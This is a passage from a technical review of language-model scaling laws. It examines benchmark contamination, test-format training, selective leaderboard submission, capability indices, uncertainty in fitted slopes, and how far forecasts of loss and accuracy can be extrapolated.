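where $\theta_i$ is a model's ability, which an item response curve links to its answers. Instead of marking each answer right or wrong, they use the probability that the model gives to the correct option, which carries more information. Ability rose roughly in a straight line with log compute. Once they had estimated the difficulty of the questions, 50 questions per benchmark were enough to compare models about as well as the traditional method does with the full set, or better.

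This supports a log-linear law for latent ability when scale is measured by compute. But $a$ and $b$ are specific to each language model, so the method doesn't estimate one slope across developers or separate a contributor's influence from the effect of compute. Checkpoints from a single training run also have the same parameter count, so any difference in compute between them comes from the number of training tokens.

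| Fit | Measure of scale | Differences between builders | Models individual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues | Parameters | Contributor effects | Yes |
| Ruan and colleagues | Compute | Slope and level for each family | No |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Parameters and tokens | Level for each family | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Compute | None | No |
| Mertens and colleagues | Compute | Developer effects | No |
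| Truong and colleagues | Compute | Separate law for each model | Yes |

No fit in the table combines compute, item-level error and contributor effects, but much of the data for such a fit already exists. Mertens and colleagues found token counts for the base models behind 770 leaderboard entries, and Hardy and colleagues used models' answers to individual questions on the leaderboard. Joining the two datasets would show whether the slope of general ability on compute varies less between contributors than its slope on model size.

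## Are gains over time real, or produced by changes in what is tested and submitted?

Models have become more capable over time, but benchmark scores exaggerate the gain in capability at a given amount of training compute. When researchers gave older and newer models the same extra training on the kind of task being tested, the newer models' lead at equal compute vanished on four of seven benchmarks and shrank on the other three. Such training can't easily explain why models can now complete much longer software tasks, but that progress doesn't show how capability depends on compute.

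Artefacts that grow over time also make the slope on compute too steep if the fit ignores dates, because newer models tend to use more compute. Including dates in the fit doesn't separate these artefacts from real progress. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues attributed to progress shared by all developers covers everything that changed between periods, including better preparation for the tests.

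### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model saw the test questions during training. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share $f$ of the questions and can solve a share $p$ of the rest. Its score is

$$f + (1-f)\,p$$

With $f = 0.2$, a model that can really solve 30% of the questions scores 44%, and one that can solve 70% scores 76%. Both scores are too high for the models' compute, but the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32. Equal contamination therefore raises scores and flattens their slope against compute. If only the stronger model had memorised the answers, the gap would grow to 46 points.

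Developers can search their own training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A search like this can't rule out that the base model was trained on the questions earlier, in data the developer doesn't have.

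Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs of contamination. Zhang and colleagues used AIME 2025, a mathematics competition from February 2025, because only models released after it could have trained on its questions. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older set of problems, and checked whether models released after the competition beat the prediction. Across 90 models, the later ones did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Even a significant difference wouldn't have proved contamination, because a developer who put more effort into competition mathematics could produce the same pattern without it.

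### Training aimed at the test format

A model can also gain by practising the type of task in a benchmark, without seeing any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this effect with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, around the time when developers began to report practices such as mixing instructions and question-answer pairs into the main training data. Their regression is

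$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute, $r$ is the guessing rate, and $c_e$ is the point below which models only guess. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and tested them all again. The material was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests, and about 600,000 worked problems for mathematics. Older models gained far more from the practice, and the newer models' lead on both benchmarks disappeared. The table also shows results for five benchmarks from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

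| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, as a share of the gap between best and worst model | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.0% | not significant |
| MMLU | 15.3% | not significant |
| GPQA | 14.5% | 0.2 points or less |
| MuSR | 12.1% | 0.2 points or less |
| BBH | 9.7% | 40% smaller, not significant |
| MATH Level 5 | 10.0% | 33% smaller, still significant |
| MMLU-Pro | 13.7% | 19% smaller, still significant |

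Part of the remaining lead on MMLU-Pro may exist because its questions have ten answer options, while most of the practice material had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the test to four options, the lead after practice fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

A further experiment shows that format matters more than knowledge on MMLU. In the usual format, the model is given all four options and picks a letter. In the alternative, it is given only the question, and the tester checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead on MMLU in this second format. They also had no significant lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, where the second format is standard, but rewriting those questions in the usual MMLU format created a lead about as large as the one on MMLU. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain a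 lead that depends on the format.

The mathematics result is more open to interpretation. Working through 600,000 problems teaches mathematics as well as the test format, so the newer models' lead on GSM8K may have been a real skill that older models could acquire with little training. The estimate is also imprecise. In a causal version of the analysis, the part of the GSM8K lead that wasn't due to test practice was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a real gain of up to about 6 points would fit the data. All 56 models also predate the first reasoning models, so the study doesn't show how much of the progress since then comes from test practice.

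Giving models equal practice strengthened the relationship between compute and accuracy. Among the older models, compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU accuracy before any practice and 95% after 64,000 practice examples. Models that had scored at the guessing rate began to differ, and the compute at which scores rose above that rate fell from about $10^{22}$ operations to $6 \times 10^{20}$. Unequal practice therefore exaggerates progress at fixed compute, but the trend with compute remains after it is removed.

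### Why a factor model can't remove a shared artefact

Suppose four models take three tests, and every model released in 2024 gets 10 extra points on each test because its developer trained it on the format.

| Model | Year | Compute | True ability | Maths | Reading | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | $10^{22}$ | 40 | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| B | 2022 | $10^{23}$ | 60 | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| C | 2024 | $10^{22}$ | 40 | 50 | 40 | 55 |
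| D | 2024 | $10^{23}$ | 60 | 70 | 60 | 75 |

The three tests correlate perfectly, so one general factor reproduces every score exactly. On the scale of the maths test, the factor levels are 40, 60, 50 and 70. Model C appears 10 points more capable than model A, although their true abilities are equal. The factor model cannot detect this because the extra points affect the scores just as ability would. If the leaderboard contained only A and D, the slope on compute would also be wrong, at 30 points per tenfold increase instead of 20.

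If the extra points appeared only on the maths test, its scores would diverge from those on the other two tests, and the factor model could assign most of the difference to a factor specific to maths. Real preparation seems to have both shared and test-specific effects. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) found in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that equal preparation makes benchmarks agree more about which models are best, so some of the effect must be specific to particular benchmarks. But four of the six tests on version 2 of the leaderboard are multiple choice, and practice at that format could raise all four scores together. To remove the shared effect, researchers need information beyond these scores, such as a record of how each model was prepared or results from a test in a different format.

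### Selective submission

A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score tends to publish a score that is too high. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A 100-point lead in the site's ratings corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%. The researchers found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

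If the ratings of $N$ versions vary randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest will on average be $d_N\sigma$ above the mean, where $d_N$ grows slowly with $N$.

| Versions tested | $d_N$ | Advantage if $\sigma$ = 6 points | Advantage if $\sigma$ = 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 | 46 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12 | 60 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 | 67 |

The size of the bias therefore depends mostly on $\sigma$, which is the main point of disagreement between the critics and LMArena. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary and about 50 points from 20 in their main text. These gains would require $\sigma$ to be about 65 and 27, respectively. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. It estimates the bias at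 about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that the bias shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

Both sides could be right about different things. With 3,000 votes, random variation in voting gives a rating a standard error of about 6 points, which is enough to produce a bias close to LMArena's figure. That estimate applies when the versions tested are equally good, so the winner was lucky and its rating will fall back. But developers usually test versions that differ in quality. If voters prefer one of them, its advantage will last, and the question is then whether pleasing Arena voters is the same as being more capable.

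Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069. The margins of error were around 20 points each, so chance alone explains the gap, yet four other models ranked between the copies. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, a gap of roughly twice its standard error. In another of their experiments, fine-tuning a model on Arena conversations raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed prompts instead of human votes, so the result may not carry over to the Arena itself.

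On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top score tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if nobody hides a result. Suppose fine-tunes of one base model have scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 10 will on average be 7.7 points above the mean, and the best of 200 will be 13.7 points above it, a gain of 6 points with no increase in compute. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by fitting the 98th percentile, which doesn't rise with the number of models. The 98th percentile is also less sensitive than the average to withheld results. If contributors withheld the worse half of their models, the average would rise by 4.0 points, but the 98th percentile would rise by only 1.4.

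### Is scaling losing its force?

Changing the set of benchmarks can make scale look more or less important. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker argues that scale has become a poorer guide to how capable a model will be, and that a larger model often fails to beat a smaller one. Her evidence came from version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on both versions.

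The results on version 1 fit the claim. The best scores on GSM8K and the truthfulness test TruthfulQA jumped between the first and second of four periods, but by the third, progress had stalled on all six benchmarks. By then, extra compute brought little or no gain on any of them except MMLU. But Zhang and colleagues think the tests were too old or badly contaminated, because the best scores on version 2 still rose with compute. If they are right, the stall on version 1 is weak evidence about scaling.

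Version 2 gives mixed evidence on whether small models have caught up. Following Hooker's approach, Zhang and colleagues counted models with more than 13 billion parameters that scored below the best small model released so far. They found many more on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro or GPQA, where larger models kept an advantage. The ceiling on MATH Level 5 scores could explain part of this difference. The best 13-billion-parameter models reach about 94% on that test, and an improvement that would raise a score from 50% to 68% would raise theirs only to 97%.

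The count is also biased towards Hooker's conclusion. It compares each large model with the best small model so far, and that best score can only rise as people submit more small models. A mediocre large model will eventually fall below it even if the effect of size never changes. In the same team's regression on size and date, the effect of size on the best scores grew over time on both MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro.

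Hooker's general claim that scaling is becoming less effective doesn't hold up on version 2, but a narrower claim about mathematics might. Among frontier models with known compute, Zhang and colleagues found no gain from extra compute on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of AIME, but a clear gain on GPQA Diamond. In mathematics, the type of training may now matter more than the amount of pre-training compute.

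### The Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single test can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests on one scale. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. This is an item response curve with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, and a model needs at least four scores to get a rating.

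Models tested on both an old and a new test let us place both tests on the same scale. For example, suppose every $\alpha_b$ is 1 and the old test's difficulty is 0. Model P scores 73% on the old test, so its capability is 1.0. Model Q scores 95% on the old test, so its capability is 2.9. It scores 50% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is also 2.9. Model R is tested only on the new test and scores 88%, which puts its capability 2.0 above that test's difficulty, at 4.9. We can therefore compare P with R, although they have no test in common.

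Errors also pass along this chain. If contamination had raised Q's score on the old test from 90% to 95%, its true capability would be 2.2, and the ratings of the new test and of model R would both be 0.7 too high. Using many tests and many linking models reduces the effect of an error in any one link, but it won't help if most models have the same kind of advantage on the older tests.

Epoch AI uses a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its most recent estimate is that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier estimate put the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, with a warning that ratings from before 2023 are very uncertain. These trends are over calendar time, so they include the effects of growing compute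 budgets as well as better methods.

### Does capability have a unit?

The size of a point on the index is partly a convention. When Epoch AI launched the index, the frontier was improving by about 0.6 units a year, and the later figure of 14 or 15 points mostly reflects a change of scale. This change is harmless, because multiplying every rating by a constant can't turn steady progress into acceleration. A more serious objection is that we could also stretch one part of the scale more than another without changing the order of the models. General capability has no natural unit, like the metre or the second, that we could use to decide which version is right.

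If we count every point below the frontier's April 2024 level as 1.9 points, the earlier pace of 8 points a year becomes about 15, and the acceleration disappears. The benchmark scores provide little evidence against this rescaling. For an old test that covers only the lower part of the scale, dividing $\alpha_b$ by 1.9 gives exactly the same predicted scores. Only tests that span both parts of the scale could distinguish the two scalings, and only if we assume that every test follows the same S-shaped curve.

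Epoch AI replies that the scale is linear in theory, so a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in these points. One example is the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. This is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year corresponds to a roughly sevenfold increase in task length each year.

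Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024, smaller and later than the 90% acceleration in the index. A follow-up tested four measures. An index built only from mathematics benchmarks also accelerated, but WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, did not.

Agreement between these measures is less reassuring than it looks, because the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Suppose reasoning ability improves by a constant 2 units a year and factual knowledge by a constant 0.5. If reasoning makes up 30% of the overall score and factual knowledge 70%, measured progress is 0.95 units a year. If new tests reverse those weights, measured progress rises to 1.55 units a year, a 63% increase due entirely to the choice of tests. Many benchmarks created since 2024 do focus on mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning.

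Some comparisons of speed don't depend on the units of the capability scale. If one group of models takes a year to improve from model P's level to model Q's, and another group takes two years, the first group is faster on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The faster pace of reasoning models would hold on any such scale wherever they and the non-reasoning models covered the same range. The claim that progress sped up in 2024 is weaker, because it compares the speed of different models over different parts of the scale. Claims that extra compute brings constant or diminishing returns have the same problem.

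### Tests that tuning explains poorly

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects. A model gets credit only when its work is at least as good as a human professional's. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By then GPT-4.5 had scored 84.6% on MMLU-Pro, so a high exam score didn't mean a model could do professional work.

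A model can't produce a finished project by guessing or by having practised multiple-choice questions. Developers may well train their models on similar freelance work, but a model that learns to do that work to a professional standard has gained the ability the index is meant to measure. A rising score on a test like this would be hard to dismiss as an artefact, but the launch result alone can't show a trend.

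METR's time horizons show a real gain. The longest horizon rose from about one hour in early 2025 to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, though estimates for such long tasks are very uncertain. A model can't complete a programming task that takes a skilled person several hours just by being familiar with a multiple-choice format. METR also tests these models on the same set of tasks, so a change of benchmarks can't explain the rise.

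Part of this progress may be specific to programming. METR's tasks are fairly self-contained and come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR warns that results on them don't carry over directly to other work. Developers also put a lot of effort into making models better at coding, so models may have improved less in other fields.

The rise in time horizons is still good evidence that capability has grown, at least on software tasks. But it doesn't show how much capability rises with training compute. Measuring that would require running the same test on many models whose training compute is known, and developers of frontier models often keep that figure secret. The rise could come from larger training runs, more reinforcement learning, better software around the models, or more computation spent on each task.

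## How uncertain are these fits, and how far can they be extrapolated?

Larger models score higher on average, but nobody can predict the score of one new model with much confidence, and the published standard errors understate even the uncertainty in the average. Forecasts of prediction loss can be very accurate. One came within 0.2% for a training run that used 300 times as much compute as the forecast. Forecasts of benchmark accuracy are much less reliable, and one standard curve was off by 12 percentage points when extrapolated tenfold beyond its data.

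### Four kinds of uncertainty

A forecast from a scaling law can be wrong because the average slope is imprecisely estimated, slopes differ between groups of models, a new model differs from others of its size, or the equation has the wrong shape. A standard error usually covers only the first of these errors. The table gives rough sizes of these errors for raw leaderboard scores, calculated from the variances that Hardy and colleagues published.

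| Quantity | Uncertainty (standard error or standard deviation, in points) |
|---|---|
| Average slope on the same six benchmarks | at least 0.5 |
| Average slope on similar benchmarks in general | at least 2.4 |
| Slope for one benchmark, contributor, architecture and deployment type | 10.3 |
| Score of one new 10-billion-parameter model on one of the six benchmarks | 12.6 |
| Choice of equation | not covered by any of these figures |

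The first two figures assume equal group sizes, so the true errors are larger. Even so, the average slope of about 11 points is clearly positive. When the average is generalised to other benchmarks of the same kind, its 95% interval is wide, from about 5 to 17 points, because the sample has only six benchmarks.

The fourth row is for a model from an unfamiliar contributor, with an unfamiliar architecture and type of tuning. Its 95% interval extends about 25 points either side of the prediction, more than twice the average gain from a tenfold increase in size. More data would make the average slope more precise but would barely narrow this interval, because most of its width comes from real differences between models.

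### How many independent models are there?

Pseudo-replication makes the average slope look more precise than it is. We can express the loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of independent models that would be as informative as the actual ones. If $n$ models fall into groups of $m$, and two models from the same group have a correlation of $\rho$ after accounting for size, then

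$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 4,281 submissions fall evenly into the 119 architecture groups and $\rho$ is 0.3 (an assumed value, not a measured one). Each group then has about 36 models, the denominator is 11.5, and the effective sample size is about 370. Standard errors that treat every submission as independent would be too small by a factor of $\sqrt{11.5} \approx 3.4$.

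Doubling the number of submissions from the same architectures would raise the effective sample size only to about 384, and adding more could never raise it above $119/0.3 \approx 397$. Real groups also vary widely in size. If the typical submission belonged to a group of 180 models instead of 36, the effective sample size would be about 78.

The formula is for an average, and it applies in full to a slope only if all the models in a group are the same size. Groups that span many sizes lose less information if the slope is the same in every group. On this leaderboard the slopes differ, so the number of groups still limits how precisely we can estimate the average slope.

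### Standard errors that shrink with every resampling

Hardy and colleagues fit their latent regression to 500 random sets of questions. Fit $b$ gives a slope and a standard error $\mathrm{SE}_b$, and they calculate the standard error of the combined slope as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_b 1/\mathrm{SE}_b^2}}$$

If every fit had a standard error of 0.03, the combined standard error would be $0.03/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.0013$. With 50,000 sets of questions instead of 500, it would be 0.00013, even though nobody had tested another model.

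They justify the formula on the grounds that each fit draws its questions independently, but the same models appear in all 500 fits. If the large models on the leaderboard happen to be unusually good for their size, the slope will be too steep in every fit, and averaging won't remove that error. If the errors of any two fits had a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard error would be $0.03 \times \sqrt{0.5 + 0.5/500} \approx 0.021$, about 16 times what the formula gives.

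Hardy and colleagues state that the models are "held fixed across replications". For a conclusion about these models alone, the relevant error comes from the spread of slopes between question sets. For general ability, that error is about $0.18/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.008$. A conclusion about other models must account for which models people happened to submit, and the formula omits most of that variation. The individual standard errors are probably too small as well, since the regression has no term for shared architecture.

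The same problem affects the slope reliability of 0.97. Hardy and colleagues calculate it by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance between fits. Errors that all the fits share don't add to that variance, so the subtraction removes too much and makes the reliability slightly too high.

Resampling whole model families would fix most of this:

1. Draw 119 architecture groups at random with replacement, keeping all the models in each group that comes up.
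2. Fit the latent regression to these models on several random sets of questions, and average the slopes.
3. Repeat many times. The standard deviation of the averages is the standard error.

Drawing families 50 times, with ten sets of questions per draw, would require 500 fits, the same number as before. If a family is drawn twice, all its fine-tunes are counted twice, so the spread of results reflects how much the slope depends on a few popular architectures. The method would still not account for dependence between architectures, such as training on similar text.

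Even so, the slope would probably still be clearly positive. If general ability has a standard deviation of 1 unit among models of the same size, and the data are equivalent to 370 independent models, the standard error is about $1/(0.5\sqrt{370}) \approx 0.10$. The 95% interval for the slope of 1.05 would then be roughly 0.85 to 1.25, which is much wider than the published formula would give but still far from zero.

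### Prediction intervals for untested models

A better basis for uncertainty is to treat model families as the sample. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, do this with a close relative of Sloth. The skills of model $i$ in family $l$ are

$$\theta_i^{(l)} = \alpha_l + \beta^{\top} x_i^{(l)}$$

As in Sloth, $x$ contains log size, log training tokens and their product, and all families share the slopes $\beta$. But the family intercept $\alpha_l$ is drawn at random from a normal distribution, whereas in Sloth it is a fixed number. An S-shaped curve with a floor at the score expected from guessing converts skills into an expected benchmark score, and actual scores vary around that expected score.

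Cai and colleagues prove that as the number of families, $N$, grows, the estimates approach the true values and their errors become normally distributed, with a size proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Both results assume that the equations are right. Adding more models from the same families doesn't guarantee either result.

They fitted the model to 285 language models from 170 families, using 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They chose four skills and tied each to a benchmark that they assumed measures only that skill. A unit of skill is one standard deviation between families. Standard errors are in brackets.

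| Skill | Benchmark | Slope on log size | Slope on log tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH Level 5 | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.09) |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.09) |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.08) |
| Logic and language | BBH | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.15) |

All of these slopes are positive, but some are imprecise. The effect of tokens on the BBH skill, for example, could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.75. The estimated errors are probably too small, because Cai and colleagues count a base model and its instruction-tuned version as two independent families, even though pairs such as Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct share nearly all their training.

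The prediction interval for an untested model is the middle 95% of its simulated scores. Each simulation draws plausible slopes, then a plausible $\alpha_l$ given the scores of the other models in the family, and then a score. The method was tested on models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, after being fitted to data that included smaller models from the same families.

Nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the actual scores on the 12 benchmarks. The main text gives no exact coverage rate, and the ten models it lists come from only six developers' model series, so the test can't reliably distinguish 95% coverage from somewhat lower coverage. Most intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR were wide, mainly because scores scattered around the curve rather than because the slopes were imprecise. Adding more model families would therefore narrow them only slightly.

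These intervals apply only to families whose smaller models were included in the fit, and an entirely new family would be harder to predict. They also assume that all families have the same slopes. Cai and colleagues leave letting slopes differ between families to future work.

### Measuring ability with fewer questions

Item response scaling laws can make testing more families less expensive. The usual method predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, which takes seven fitted numbers for every combination of model and benchmark. The law by Truong and colleagues needs only two for each language model. They estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each question once, from existing results, and reuse them for new models.

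Once the difficulties are known, a tester can choose questions that match the model's ability. In the simplest item response model, a question that a model answers correctly with probability $p$ provides $p(1-p)$ units of information about its ability, which is 0.25 for a question with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 10% chance. Fifty questions with a 50% chance therefore provide as much information as about 139 with a 10% chance, and give an ability estimate with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{50 \times 0.25} \approx 0.28$.

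Truong and colleagues needed 50 questions per benchmark to match the traditional method, which they describe as a 99.9% reduction. That figure matches 50 questions out of all 37,682, but 50 from each of ten benchmarks would be a 98.7% reduction.

The savings come after the initial calibration, but calibration may also need fairly few models. In simulations, using the probability of a correct answer instead of a right-or-wrong mark allowed reliable calibration with as few as two models, 30 to 60 times fewer than usual. The test was optimistic because the simulated probabilities contained very little noise. Better measurement reduces only the error in each model's estimated ability, so it can't replace a larger number of independent model families.

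### Straight lines and curves

The choice of equation matters most outside the range of the data. The S-shaped curve already makes accuracy level off, so the harder question is whether ability itself keeps rising at the same rate.

Two possible laws for general ability are a straight line, $1.05x$, and a curve, $1.25x - 0.1x^2$, where $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters in billions.

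| Parameters | Straight line | Bending curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 billion | 1.05 | 1.15 | −0.10 |
| 100 billion | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 trillion | 3.15 | 2.85 | 0.30 |
| 10 trillion | 4.20 | 3.40 | 0.80 |

Most models on the leaderboard have between about 0.7 and 70 billion parameters, where the two laws differ by at most about 0.1. If models of the same size differ by 1 unit, 4,281 independent models would give a standard error of about 0.04 on the bend of 0.1, which is small enough to detect it. With an effective sample of 370, the standard error is about 0.15, which is too large to distinguish the two laws. An analyst who treated all 4,281 models as independent could therefore be confident about the wrong shape.

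Several fits can describe the same data almost equally well, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the Rashomon effect. Even in controlled experiments, the choice of equation can change the forecast. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law and an equation with squared logarithms to the same 221 small training runs from the Chinchilla experiments, then used each to predict the loss of larger models. The average error was 1.34% for the power law and 0.79% for the equation with squared logarithms.

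As with Sloth, a straight line in the logarithms can lead to strange choices of model size and training data. With a budget of about $10^{21}$ operations, the best model for mathematics under the law by Cai and colleagues has 70 million parameters, the smallest size they allow, and 2.4 trillion training tokens, or about 34,000 tokens per parameter. Without diminishing returns, the calculation puts as much of the budget as possible into whichever input has the steeper slope.

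A theoretical argument gives some support for curves that level off below 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the correct output that the input can resolve. If the prompt leaves out something that affects the answer, scaling cannot supply it. For example, if 10% of questions have two equally defensible answers and the key accepts one at random, the best possible score is 95% on average.

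Majumdar's argument bears only indirectly on leaderboard trends. In that framework, tasks with fully specified answers, such as arithmetic, have a ceiling of 100%, and the argument doesn't estimate how fast any leaderboard score approaches its ceiling. It is a reason to estimate a curve's upper limit from the data, but not evidence that scores are about to reach that limit.

### Tests of long-range extrapolation

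The best tests come from Delphi, an open set of models that one team trained with a single recipe. Marin's model card, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, gives their compute budgets as $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. The team published a forecast for the largest model in advance, so it couldn't adjust the equation afterwards. The card, which also appears as FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

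That success depended on how the team modelled the data. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods for predicting the loss of Delphi's seven largest runs from its 81 smaller ones. The prediction errors are in nats, the natural unit of loss.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Standard Chinchilla equation | 0.149 |
| Delphi team's own forecast | 0.018 |
| Chinchilla equation corrected by a machine-learning model | 0.009 |

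The best method's error grew from 0.005 at $10^{21}$ operations to 0.032 at $10^{23}$, so even good extrapolations become less accurate with distance. Its lead over the Delphi team's forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result for the largest run was already public.

Accuracy is harder to predict because small models may fail almost every question. Delphi models with less than $10^{22}$ operations solve only 0.5 to 2% of the problems in GSM8K, so their scores say little about when performance will take off. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving models part of the solution. They fit one curve to compute and the amount of help together:

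$$\text{accuracy} = \max\left(F,\; L + \frac{A - L}{1 + \exp(-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3))}\right)$$

Here $C$ is log compute, $H$ is the amount of help, $F$ and $L$ set the bottom of the curve, and $A$ is the top. The forecast is the curve's value at $H = 0$.

Suppose the success rate follows a logistic curve from 0 to 100% as compute grows. Suppose also that, with full hints, a model with $10^{19}$ operations solves 10% of problems and one with $10^{20}$ solves 30%. The log-odds of success then rise by 1.35 for each tenfold increase in compute. If removing the hints lowers the log-odds by 4, the larger model would solve only 0.8% of problems. Three more tenfold increases in compute would add about 4.05 to the log-odds, so a model with $10^{23}$ operations should solve about 31% without hints.

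The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A hinted law fitted to models with at most $10^{20}$ operations came within 3 points of this score, while a standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Adding models with up to $10^{22}$ operations reduced the standard curve's error only to 12 points.

Across Delphi and four families of post-trained models, hints cut the median error from 21 to 4.3 points. In one extreme case, the standard curve predicted almost 100% for a Qwen2.5 model that scored 12%. However, van Adrichem and colleagues left out family-benchmark pairs in which every model scored above zero. The standard method does worst on the cases that remain, so hints would probably help less on most leaderboard tests.

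Random variation between training runs also affects forecast accuracy. The most accurate Delphi forecasts used hints from a stronger model that could see the solution. Their mean error was 3.3 points when scores were averaged over several runs at most of the compute budgets, compared with 10.2 points when only the original run at each budget was used. The largest model has only one run, so part of the remaining error could be random variation in its score.

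According to van Adrichem and colleagues, Held (2026) forecast Delphi's accuracy differently, by first predicting the largest model's loss and then converting that loss into accuracy using models from outside Delphi. This avoids the lack of signal in small models but assumes that models with different training recipes have the same accuracy at the same loss.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far fits can be extrapolated by leaving out progressively more of the highest-compute models. Forecasts of accuracy on one benchmark were useful only if the largest fitted model's compute was within a factor of about 100 of the target's. This isn't a universal limit, and hinted laws have extrapolated further. But all these tests used models with a shared recipe, whereas a leaderboard trend is also affected by changes in recipes.

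### Compute spent while answering

Fits on model size or training compute omit the computation a model uses to answer a question. If a model writes a longer chain of reasoning or tries the problem several times, its score can rise without any change in its parameters or training.

Repeated attempts are the easiest case to analyse. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of success per attempt on half of a benchmark's questions and a 0.1% chance on the other half.

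| Attempts | Easier half | Harder half | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 1% | 45% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

The gain from extra attempts depends on how difficulty varies across questions, which an average score on one attempt doesn't show. Truong and colleagues calculate the chance of success on each question from its difficulty and the model's ability, then average over the benchmark. They tested this on 12 models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 attempts per question, and describe the evidence as preliminary. Scores over several attempts count a question as solved if any attempt is right, so they overstate what a user would get without a way to recognise the right answer.

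The number of attempts can change which model looks best. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The ranking by average accuracy agreed fairly well with the ranking by success in five attempts (Kendall's tau of 0.62), but had almost no relation to the ranking by success in 50 (0.05). The models' average scores were all between 1.7% and 3.0%, so this may not apply to models whose scores differ more.

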